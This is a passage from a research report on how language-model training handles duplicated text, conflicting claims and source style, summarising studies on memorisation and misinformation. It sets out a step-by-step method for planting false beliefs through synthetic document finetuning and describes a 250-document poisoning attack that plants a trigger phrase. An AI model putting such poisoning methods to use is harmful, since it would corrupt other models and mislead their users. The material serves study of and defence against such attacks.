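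These values measure memory for wording. A paraphrase that counts as 0.13 of a copy in this test may still teach the model the claim well, because the test did not measure whether the model learned what the passage meant.

Altered copies are also very common. SlimPajama is a 627-billion-token corpus whose developers discarded about half of the original data by removing near-duplicate documents. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each and scanned part of the corpus for variants. They estimated that each passage had roughly 4,000 further copies that differed by at most 14 edits, and more than 20,000 that differed by at most 50. One source of variants was a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that all follow one template. The 100 passages were repeated unusually often, but the corpus contains over 700,000 passages with at least 1,000 exact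 copies.

Removing repeated runs of 50 tokens, the other standard method, would still leave an average of 2,500 variants within 20 edits of each passage. The method misses these variants because changing two tokens in a 100-token passage, one a third of the way from each end, leaves no unbroken run of 50.

### Reciting a text and recalling a fact

A model that can complete a sentence may still be unable to use the fact in it. Suppose a page says that "the Halden footbridge, built by public subscription after the flood, opened in 1931". To predict "1931", the model only needs to associate it with the distinctive words just before it. A user who asks "How old is the Halden footbridge?" supplies only the name. If twenty pages describe the opening differently, the name is the main cue they share, so the model reduces its loss on all of them by connecting the year with the bridge.

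In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on biographies of invented people. Models that saw only one wording of each biography learned to reproduce it but mostly failed to answer questions about the person. They could usually answer if they had instead seen several wordings, with the facts in different orders.

Results from the Hubble models suggest the same at a larger scale. Wei and colleagues asked the models for details from the invented biographies, such as where a person went to university. With 16 exact copies in the smaller corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model was almost always right if the prompt included most of the rest of the biography, but considerably less accurate if the prompt contained only the person's name. A separate model trained on paraphrases of the biographies did better from the name alone, at least when there were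 many copies.

Varied wording was not always enough, as paraphrased exam questions in the training data did not help the Hubble model answer the original questions. In one case, the researchers inserted some word puzzles into the training data in multiple-choice form, then tested the models on the same puzzles as fill-in-the-blank sentences. The models did worse the more often the multiple-choice version had appeared.

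A third experiment used more realistic text. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events and write a fact sheet about each one. It used the fact sheets to write news stories, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, social media feeds and corporate documents, along with questions that a model could answer only if it had read these documents. The researchers then trained existing models further on a mix of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text.

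Training on the varied documents raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions the most. Training on the fact sheets raised it the least, even though the model had memorised most of them almost perfectly and a person would probably find a plain list of facts easiest to learn from. The comparison is not entirely fair, because there were far fewer fact sheets and the model went through them many more times. Accuracy also rose on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training, so some of the improvement must have come from learning what these invented stories tend to be like rather than the facts themselves.

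In everyday use, recall probably matters more than recitation. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the output of three open models, including the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, with their training corpora. The longest stretch of copied text averaged 25 to 32 tokens when the prompt was the start of a training document, and 13 to 18 when it was an ordinary sentence from outside the corpus. The models reproduced a lot of text when they had no prompt, but most of it was licences, code and templates. A user who asks about migraines is therefore unlikely to get a passage from a health website word for word. If the website influenced the answer, it more likely did so through a claim that the model can put in its own words.

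### How many documents mention a fact

Recall also improves as more documents mention a fact. According to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a 2023 study by Nikhil Kandpal and others showed a clear relationship between how often two entities occur together in the training corpus and how well a model can connect them. For example, a model is more likely to know a writer's birthplace if many documents mention both the writer and the town. *PretrainRL* similarly finds that many factual errors involve facts the corpus seldom mentions.

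Such counts are only a rough guide to how often a model has met a fact. A document can mention the writer and the town without saying that one was born in the other. The count also combines pages based on independent research with pages that copied the birthplace, and it would rise just as fast if the birthplace were wrong. People also write about famous subjects in more varied ways as well as more often, so the correlation alone cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

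How well a model can recite a text seems to depend much less on how widely people discuss the text than on how many copies the model was trained on. Wei and colleagues expected their models to memorise passages from popular books better than passages from obscure ones, since the corpus would contain more writing about the popular books. When the number of copies was equal, the difference was slight in the larger model and not noticeable in the smaller one.

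### What deduplication fixes and what it misses

Deduplication reduces recitation. It also shrinks the corpus, by up to 19% for Lee and colleagues, so training takes less compute. Tests become more reliable too, because 4.6% of the pages set aside for testing on C4 had a near-duplicate in the training data before deduplication.

Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on the original and deduplicated versions of C4. Removing exact repeats cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original. It made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because enough slightly altered copies remained.

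Claims are much harder to deduplicate than pages. If a thousand websites each explain in their own words that barley tea shortens a migraine, all thousand explanations stay in the corpus, even if they all trace back to one unsupported page. Together they supply the varied wording that seems to help recall most. Exact copies of a sentence can also survive deduplication. The 17-word barley sentence above is too short for the 50-token rule, and if writers paste it into otherwise different articles, MinHash treats those articles as different too. The story of the misplaced decimal point in spinach research could spread through a corpus this way.

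Shilov and colleagues mention semantic deduplication, a newer approach that compares pages by meaning and could catch some of the paraphrases. But two laboratories that independently reach the same result also publish pages with similar meanings, and removing one of those pages discards real evidence.

Deduplication can also remove the source of a claim while keeping the claim. Lee and colleagues point out that attributions often recur across documents, so cutting repeated passages could delete just the attribution. For example, a news agency might end every story with the same long note on who reported and funded it. The exact-repeat method would cut most copies of the note and leave the stories, whose text differs. Lee and colleagues raised this as a possibility but did not measure how often it happens.

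### Whether removing copies weakens rare facts

If repetition helps a model memorise text, removing copies might also make it worse at recalling true facts that few people write about. For example, a local newspaper article may be the only original source for the date a bridge opened, and twenty other sites may have republished it. Deduplication would cut the model's exposure to that date from 21 documents to one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that answering questions from memory depends on memorisation, and that they did not study the possible harms of deduplication.

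Tests of general prediction are mostly reassuring about deduplication. In one set of experiments, smaller models trained on deduplicated text predicted unique pages about as well as models trained on the original, and did worse only on pages with duplicates in the original training data. The larger models predicted Wikipedia text better after exact repeats were removed, which suggests that deduplication didn't erase much factual knowledge. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that small models had a higher loss after extra deduplication of C4. But the test pages came from ordinary C4, so the higher loss may only reflect weaker memory for repeated text. All of these results are averages over many pages, so they could hide the loss of thousands of obscure facts.

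The Hubble results are more worrying for the bridge example. Sixteen copies of a biography had a large effect on what the 8-billion-parameter model could reproduce, so going from 21 copies to one could well make the date unrecoverable. But the copies would mainly have helped the model complete the newspaper's own sentences. Paraphrases would have done more to help it answer a reader who asks about the bridge by name, and MinHash tends not to remove paraphrases.

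Deduplication should slightly improve recall of a fact that appears on only one page, unless the developer fills the freed space with other text. That page has no copies to remove, and when deduplication halves the size of a corpus, as it did for SlimPajama, the page makes up twice as large a share of what remains. Memorisation in the Hubble models depended on this kind of relative frequency. The facts most at risk are those with a single original and many copies, though losing false claims with the same history would be welcome. None of these experiments measured recall of such facts directly, which would mean deduplicating a corpus and then testing recall separately for facts with one original source and facts with several.

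## How training settles claims that contradict each other

Pages that survive deduplication often disagree. Suppose fifty pages give the right opening year for the Halden footbridge, 1931, and fifty give a wrong one. If the wrong pages repeat five separate mistakes, ten pages each, a model that reproduces the frequencies in its corpus gives 1931 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong year 0.1. The right year is far ahead only because the wrong pages disagree with one another. If all fifty had instead copied one page that says 1913, both years would get 0.5. With sixty copies, 1913 would get about 0.55 and 1931 about 0.45.

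Researchers call this frequency matching. It minimizes the next-token loss when a model has no other information to use, as in the earlier oven temperature example. The effect of false pages therefore depends on both their number and how they are divided among different versions.

The way a chatbot picks its words can widen these gaps. It usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, adjusted by a setting called temperature. At temperature τ, the program raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely token even more likely. If each year is a single token, the chance that the chatbot answers 1931 is as follows.

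| Pages in the corpus | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 right, 50 wrong in five versions | 50% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 50 right, 50 copies of one wrong year | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 right, 60 copies of one wrong year | 45% | 41% | 29% |

*Transcendence* (2024) describes low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts whose work a model learned from. This vote can make the model better than any one of those experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that this requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated. Copied errors are correlated, so sixty copies of one mistake count as sixty votes. As the temperature approaches zero, the chatbot in the last row would output 1913 every time, and its user couldn't tell from its answers that the corpus was almost evenly divided.

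Real models can come close to the tie in the middle row. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four models on short biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the models saw two biographies, identical except for the university or the employer. When prompted for the disputed detail, the models gave the second biography's version for 486 to 503 of the 1,000 people.

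Pham and colleagues also compared these models with others trained on only one biography per person. Both kinds narrowed down their predictions in the same way through most layers, and the models trained on conflicting biographies became less certain only in the last few. The researchers found no common mechanism that settles conflicts. Their results suggest that separate parts of the model retrieve each version and that the prompt determines which signal is stronger. The results were less clear for real-world facts. In one model, replacing a single layer's activations switched 66.5% of the answers about invented people but only 30.3% of those about real subjects.

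### Does training favour the correct answer?

In the footbridge example, the truth can come first merely because the errors are split. An experiment has to rule this out before it can show that training favors truth. Konstantin Krestnikov (2026) does this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using small models trained from scratch on mathematics. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors are random, such as a wrong number at one step. In another, the wrong solutions for each type of problem all follow the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

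The usual test compares the correct solution with one wrong solution. By that test, a frequency-matching model would seem to prefer 1931, at 0.5, to any of the five wrong years at 0.1. Krestnikov instead adds up the probability of every error that the program writing the corpus could have made:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false_i))

A frequency-matching model scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors can take. Each problem had 12 possible errors on average. The results below are averages over four training runs.

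| Model size (parameters) | Share against random errors | Share against a consistent false rule | The same, for solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, training favoured the correct solution over random errors by nine percentage points. A differently built corpus gave almost the same result, 59.4%. The usual tests would have exaggerated the effect three- to fourfold, because they compare the correct solution only with the one error that appeared in the corpus for each problem. In that comparison, the correct solution had 77.6% of the probability and ranked above the error for 87.4% of problems. The model could not predict which error a problem would come with, so it also spread probability over wrong solutions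 it had never seen, which the usual tests leave out.

The low figures for smaller models don't show that they preferred errors, because small models give a lot of probability to solutions that never occurred in training. In a related arithmetic test, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64.1% after training on a corpus with no errors, while one with 86 million scored 99.7%. On the second corpus, models with 12 million parameters or more preferred correct solutions.

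The correct solution had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any model size. Its share was slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, were also within about a percentage point of 50%. The same happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced names consistently in half of the text, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models gave the original paragraph the higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs, where chance is 50%.

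Frequency determined the outcome when no preference offset it. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model ranked the false answer above the correct one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. These comparisons are fair because the rule produces only one false answer per problem. Random errors needed a much larger majority to prevail. When they outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected if it had matched their frequency.

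The truth did win against one consistent false rule, which added a fixed number to the first product in a calculation and left the remaining steps correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so the results don't show that every consistent falsehood can match the truth.

### The compression explanation

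Compression might explain these results. A model that predicts text well can also be used to store that text in less space. A few rules of arithmetic are enough to reproduce thousands of correct answers, whereas random errors must be stored one by one. A consistent false rule is about as compact as the true one, which would explain the tie. Krestnikov originally offered two experiments as evidence for this mechanism but has withdrawn both.

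One study increased the number of false rules for each type of problem and chose among them at random. This should favor the correct answer, because a model then has to store which false rule goes with which problem. But going from one false rule to two left the correct answer's share of the probability almost unchanged, at 47.9% before and 47.8% after. Its success rate on the usual test rose from 47% to 79% only because the false answers split the remaining probability between them.

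The other experiment kept a single false rule, which added a number from a table, and made the rule longer by growing the table from 1 entry to 64. The correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one false answer in the corpus, but fell to 51.3% against every answer the table could produce. Compression may still be part of the explanation, but neither experiment supports it.

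A later experiment by Krestnikov suggests that models favor the correct answer less when the errors in the corpus are predictable. Each problem had about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers, and Krestnikov chose one for the corpus either at random or by a rule that a model can learn, based on the last digit of a number in the problem. In a 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer's share was 54.9% with random errors and 43.4% with rule-based ones. The gap was similar at 3.08 billion parameters. Even so, the correct answer remained nearly twice as probable as the wrong answer used in the corpus. The lower share could also mean that the model had learned the arithmetic less well.

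These models are tiny by current standards, and the larger ones trained for less than half of one pass through the data. Mathematics also favours the truth because a model can learn to calculate a correct answer, whereas no rule produces the opening year of a footbridge. For arbitrary facts like that, the truth may lose even its modest advantage over random errors. The result would then depend only on how many pages make each claim and how the errors are divided among different wrong answers. Formal style can also break ties between equally common claims, as the next section describes.

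### Overwriting what a model already knows

Contradictions can also arise after a model's initial pretraining, because developers often update a model by continuing to pretrain it on newer text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested what happens when that text contradicts what the model learned earlier. They paired each of 52 well-known facts with a plausible falsehood, for example that the fastest animal is the tiger or that the capital of France is Marseille. They wrote out both versions in the style of social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic papers. Then they trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on these texts for about 12,000 steps, varying the share of false ones.

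| Share of training texts that were false | Responses that gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for 50% to 100% false text, but the detailed results support that figure only for the top two levels. Typically another 25% to 35% of responses matched neither answer, and that share changed little as the proportion of false text rose. The models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one instead of becoming unsure. With equal numbers of true and false texts, the true answer probably kept a small lead, which makes sense because the models had been trained on these facts many times before the experiment.

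Models tended to switch to the false answer abruptly, after a long stretch with little change. Churina and colleagues also looked for where the change occurred in the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers. When at least half of the texts were false, the damage was concentrated in layers 25 to 36. In the cheetah example, the model still favoured "cheetah" up to layer 24, lost that preference around layer 28 and strongly favoured "tiger" by the final layer. Copying activations from an unaltered model into a late layer restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases, so some of the original knowledge was still usable. The repair worked less well the more strongly a model favoured the falsehood.

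This training was much harsher than an ordinary update, because the models were trained only on texts about these 52 facts. Many of them later began repeating themselves. When asked for its reasoning, one that had learned "Marseille" responded with questions about where to stay on a long weekend. The researchers also attribute a large drop in commonsense reasoning to the false texts. That is doubtful for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose score on the same test fell about as much after similar training without any falsehoods.

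A model can also change its answer without changing its belief, since a belief, as used here, must carry over to related tasks. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this with a guessing game in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, a simple program had to find the capital among eight cities by asking the model questions like "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than when the model had been trained on true statements. Most of the models had learned the false answer but did not use it consistently.

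Undoing the training was harder than the direct answers suggested. Further training on text that left out the affected countries did not remove the false capitals. Training on the true statements brought the right capital back in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But in an experiment where falsehoods had earlier replaced the true statements, the program found the right city only 10.8% of the time after this correction, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 88.4% for models that received the same correction but had never seen the falsehoods. The result comes from three runs with one small model. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they usually do on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

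Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a model on text in which such posts made up less than 2% of the tokens, then asked it open-ended questions about the fires. It mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13.

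In a follow-up, models still learned the false story from passages that gave the correct number, 24, if those passages said "arrests for arson". This complicates the counting in the footbridge example, because pages that disagree about a figure may agree on the story around it. The count could then be split among several false figures, while the false story adds up across pages as a single copied claim would.

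### How many pages it takes

A single document can affect what a model believes if training concentrates on it, but adding more documents soon makes little difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts. The model believed 8% of the facts after training on one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. In ordinary pretraining, the same documents would make up a far smaller part of the corpus.

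In a better-known result, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents could teach models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. This may not mean that a few pages are enough at any scale when other pages contradict them, because the trigger was a rare string that other pages had no reason to contain. Gibberish followed it practically every time it appeared in the corpus, so the model could learn the pattern without unlearning anything else.

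A model is less likely to learn a false claim about a well-known fact because many pages state the fact correctly. Suppose 100,000 pages say that a famous bridge opened in 1931 and another 250 say 1913. The false pages make up a quarter of one percent of the total, so a model that repeats claims as often as they appear in its training data would hardly ever give the wrong year. If only three pages gave the right year, the same model would almost always give the wrong one. The risk therefore depends less on the number of false pages than on the ratio of supporting to contradicting pages. Researchers have measured this ratio for some medical claims.

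## Whether expert style and claimed credentials add weight during training

During pretraining, a model could learn that certain kinds of page tend to be right, and then learn more readily from a professor's article than from a forum post. If so, counting the pages for and against a claim would miss that some pages influence the model more than others. Two groups of researchers have tested this by training models on invented or false facts. One found that formal text influences models somewhat more than informal text when the two disagree. The other found almost no difference whether documents name famous institutions, fictional ones or none at all.

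### Planting a claim with synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning means training a model further on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Researchers control every document, so they can change who vouches for a claim without changing the claim. This report takes its definition of belief from Slocum and colleagues, who used this method.

1. They prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. For the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, the description includes a discoverer, a mechanism in the brain and a hedge fund that profited.
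2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks. It then came up with specific documents of each kind and wrote them.
3. A language model criticised and revised each document.
4. The researchers put a short marker in front of every document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
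5. They finetuned a chatbot on the mixture with the usual next-token loss, but did not train it to predict the marker.

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 pages from C4. Writing the documents for one claim cost about $80. The researchers planted 24 false claims, one at a time, at four levels of plausibility.

| Level | Example of a planted claim |
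|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The claims mostly passed the belief tests, except for the egregious errors. The models used the claims in practical tasks. For example, one model asked to fix a trading program proposed building in the Fibonacci effect. Warning a model that its training had included something false lowered belief only slightly. In four-turn debates against another model, the trained models usually held their position and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning also did little to reduce belief. A version of Qwen3-32B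 trained on the cake claim noted that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

Egregious claims produced less coherent results. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. In the test of internal representations, ordinary truth probes classified most planted claims as true, and the main exceptions were again the egregious ones. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to detect planted falsehoods. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed every claim about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

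The results for recent events are the least surprising, since the model found many of those claims plausible before any training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* later provided further evidence that planted beliefs are durable. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact held up better when challenged than a model trained to adopt whatever facts its prompt supplied.

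It is less certain how far a planted belief spreads. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to measure related beliefs in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probability assigned to the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the probabilities of statements that should have become more likely as a result hardly changed. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, which partly replicates the method, argues that measurement is the main difficulty because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs.

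### Changing who vouches for the claim

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) found that models absorb more from text whose source label has proved reliable, which gave Slocum and colleagues reason to expect credentials to matter. To test for a similar effect, they had a language model rewrite the finished documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible. The table illustrates each edit with invented sentences.

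| Edit | How a sentence might read afterwards | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known people and institutions | "The Culinary Institute of America recommends 450°F for rapid protein coagulation in cake batter." | No difference |
| Believable fictional ones | "The Harrow Baking Institute recommends 450°F for rapid protein coagulation in cake batter." | No difference |
| No affiliations or other marks of credibility | "Rapid protein coagulation in cake batter requires 450°F." | No difference |
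| Everyday language instead of technical terms | "Bake your cake at 450°F so it sets quickly." | Lower on some tests |

The model's belief was about equally strong in all three cases. If the model gave extra weight to claimed credentials, belief should have been strongest with the famous institutions and weakest with none. The tests could detect a drop in belief, since switching to everyday language produced one. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large effect of credentials, at least when a model reads thousands of documents that agree, but it could have missed a small effect.

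The result for everyday language is harder to interpret. Belief fell most clearly on a test in which the model reads two long descriptions, one of the real world and one of a world where the claim is true, and decides which is more likely. Both descriptions are full of technical language, so a model that had learned the claim in plain words may have had more trouble recognising it there. Rewriting the documents in everyday language also often made them more generic, so they may have lost details that supported the claim. Slocum and colleagues conclude that technical markers of authority may help marginally.

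Credentials can still affect the model's answers, because the model learns them along with the claim. The description of the Fibonacci effect credits it to a "Dr. Elena Marconi" and cites an Oxford Financial Mathematics Institute, both invented. When the trained model proposed its changes to the trading program, it cited Marconi's 2018 research and the institute's studies in support. Such citations may persuade readers even if the credentials did nothing to strengthen the model's belief.

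### What mattered more than credentials

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues started with deliberately poor documents. These contradicted the description of the false world, supported the claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". The researchers then improved one quality at a time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each raised belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less.

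The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. Using more prompts made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but greatly improved its performance on tasks that depended on the claim indirectly. This fits the earlier evidence that varied wording helps a model recall a fact when asked an unfamiliar question.

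Belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For egregious claims, belief kept increasing with more documents. For more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as training on 40,000 different ones for the same number of steps. For one egregious claim, however, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones reduced belief from 80% to 50%. These thresholds are specific to this procedure, since the Qwen3-8B experiment described earlier produced belief in a few false facts after one document each.

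The more probability Llama put on a false answer before training, the more firmly it tended to believe the claim afterwards. The researchers measured these probabilities with multiple-choice questions, and on most tests they accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in belief among the 24 claims.

### Documents that say they are false

Slocum and colleagues also tried to make documents less credible by beginning each one with a statement that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. A longer warning listed the false details, and another version called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones.

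The models could understand the warnings. When the researchers asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models readily identified them as false. Either they did not use this ability during training, or they used it and learned the claim anyway. The loss does little to discourage either outcome, since the model still has to predict "450°F" after the warning, and it can do so by strengthening the general association between cakes and that temperature.

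An instruction to pretend the false facts were true was one kind of warning that did work. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with this instruction, and once they removed it, the model no longer stated the claims as fact. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents only weakened belief. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role it was playing, so its usual answers did not change.

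These results suggest that corrections on the web may not work well. A model may still learn that barley tea shortens migraines even if the notice on the barley tea page survives text extraction and stays next to the claim. A correction may work better if it also includes a competing claim, such as a plain statement that barley tea has no effect on migraines, but the experiments did not test this.

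### When formal and informal text disagree

Writing style may have more influence than names. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) gave language models information written in the style of tweets, blogs, news reports and research papers. As the style became more credible, the models followed the information more often and their answers became less accurate.

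Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether the style of training text affects which of two conflicting claims a model adopts. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of details, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. Five biographies in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. The people did not exist, so LLaMA2-7B had no earlier knowledge of them. Each version appeared equally often, so a preference for one could not be due to frequency.

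After five passes through the biographies, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to short statements of the two versions:

Pr(A, B) = (number of pairs where p(s_A) > p(s_B)) / N

s_A is the statement that agrees with the biographies in style A, s_B is the one that agrees with those in style B, and N is the number of pairs. A score of 50% means no preference.

| Style A against style B | Average score for A | Range across the five details |
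|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 55.0–80.1% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% | 53.4–75.5% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 52.5–77.6% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% | 54.3–76.0% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% | 48.1–74.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3–55.5% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% | 45.8–54.7% |

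The formal styles beat the informal ones, and there was practically no preference within either group. Newspapers still beat novels by 64.8% to 35.2% when the researchers phrased the test statements like a novel, so the preference was not simply for text that resembled the test statements. The scores for individual details were much less stable, which makes the averages more trustworthy than any single figure. With the new phrasing, the score for birth dates fell from 80.1% to 57.0%, and the score for subjects of study rose from 63.7% to 83.5%.

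All four models, two English and two Chinese, preferred newspapers over social media, with scores from 57.2% to 77.3%. Within the Pythia family, larger models showed a stronger preference. The models also learned formal biographies faster when there was no conflict between texts. They might therefore favor formal text partly because it presents facts more plainly, much as directness helped in the synthetic documents.

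Li, Cao and colleagues propose a different explanation, that models learn to favour features of text that tends to agree with other text in the training data. If newspaper-style pages tend to agree with other pages and novels tend not to, a model can learn to rely more on newspaper style. To test this, they attributed biographies to invented newspapers, with openings such as "According to" followed by the newspaper's name. For some people, they added neutral biographies that matched the version given by one group of newspapers or the other. The model showed almost no preference when the two groups had equal support. When one group had nine times as many supporting biographies as the other, the model favoured that group's version even for people with no supporting biographies.

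With the same method, the preference for newspaper style disappeared when newspapers and novels had equal support, and reversed when support favoured novels by nine to one. Plain presentation alone would not explain this. The position of the source also mattered. When the researchers moved the newspaper's name to the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups. A name at the end cannot help a model predict the words before it, and many web pages put information about the author at the bottom.

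### How a model could learn what truthful authors sound like

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) offer a broader account of how a model could come to connect style with truth. They treat the corpus as the work of many authors, or "agents", some of whom are usually right and others often wrong. If the accurate agents also share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, a model can group them into a "truthful persona". It can then infer from a passage what kind of author is writing and continue in the same way. The persona is a cluster of authors in the model's internal representations, so the hypothesis does not require the model to have a personality.

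The evidence from a real model comes from tests of Alpaca, an early chatbot, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe that read only the question could predict somewhat better than chance whether Alpaca would answer truthfully. Finetuning Alpaca on true answers raised its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39.0% to 74.4%, while finetuning on false answers lowered it to 9.8%. Training on ordinary quiz questions did not bring this improvement, so practice in answering questions does not explain the gain.

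Part of the effect might come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often the right answer to a TruthfulQA question. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful finetuning raised the rate of truthful answers only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error, although untruthful finetuning lowered it to 30.7%. Joshi and colleagues also did not identify which features the model used.

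Their arithmetic experiment shows more clearly how a persona could form. They trained small models from scratch on equations, each labelled with the agent that produced it. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, the true meaning might be addition, so 3 and 2 give 5, and the false one subtraction, so they give 1. Agents A, B and C used all four operators in the training data, while agents D to G used only three. The experiment tested how the models would complete equations from D to G that used the fourth.

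In one corpus, agents A and B were nearly always right about the four operators, and agent C was nearly always wrong. The model had seen agent G answer correctly on three of the operators, and it gave correct answers for G on the fourth as well. It gave wrong answers for agent D, which had been wrong on all three. In another corpus, A, B and C were each right about two operators, with little overlap, so no group of agents was truthful in general. The model then gave wrong answers for G on the fourth operator, because the agent most similar to G was wrong about it. Both corpora contained the correct meaning of every operator, but only the first allowed the model to carry an agent's reliability over to a new operator.

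Probing also showed that the model computed both the true and the false answer before outputting one. If larger models do the same, a question written in the style of a conspiracy website might lead to a false answer that a neutral question would not.

The labels made the task easier than it is on the web, where a model usually has to infer the author from the text and expert style could mislead it. If formal medical prose is accurate on most subjects, a model may treat it as a sign of a truthful author, even on a page that uses such prose to promote barley tea. The hypothesis implies this, but Joshi and colleagues did not test whether a model is more likely to believe a false claim written in the style of accurate authors.

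### Why the results can both be right

Li, Cao and colleagues used five biographies to support each version of an unfamiliar fact, so even a weak preference for newspaper style could decide the outcome. In the synthetic document experiments, thousands of documents supported one version and the finetuning data contained no organised opposition, so a preference that can decide between equally supported versions might make no visible difference.

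The experiments also differed in what they changed. Adding or removing an institution's name leaves a document's technical style intact. Slocum and colleagues did change the style in one edit, and belief then fell on some tests, as *Formality is Favored* would predict. The evidence that style adds weight is therefore more consistent than it first appears, but the evidence for claimed credentials is weak.

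The fictional institutions may have added nothing because they had no history, since the invented newspapers gained influence only after other biographies had agreed with them. That does not explain why famous institutions also failed to strengthen Llama's belief, as it had presumably been trained on many accurate pages that mentioned them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models do respond to such cues in a prompt, where more credible sources influence answers more.

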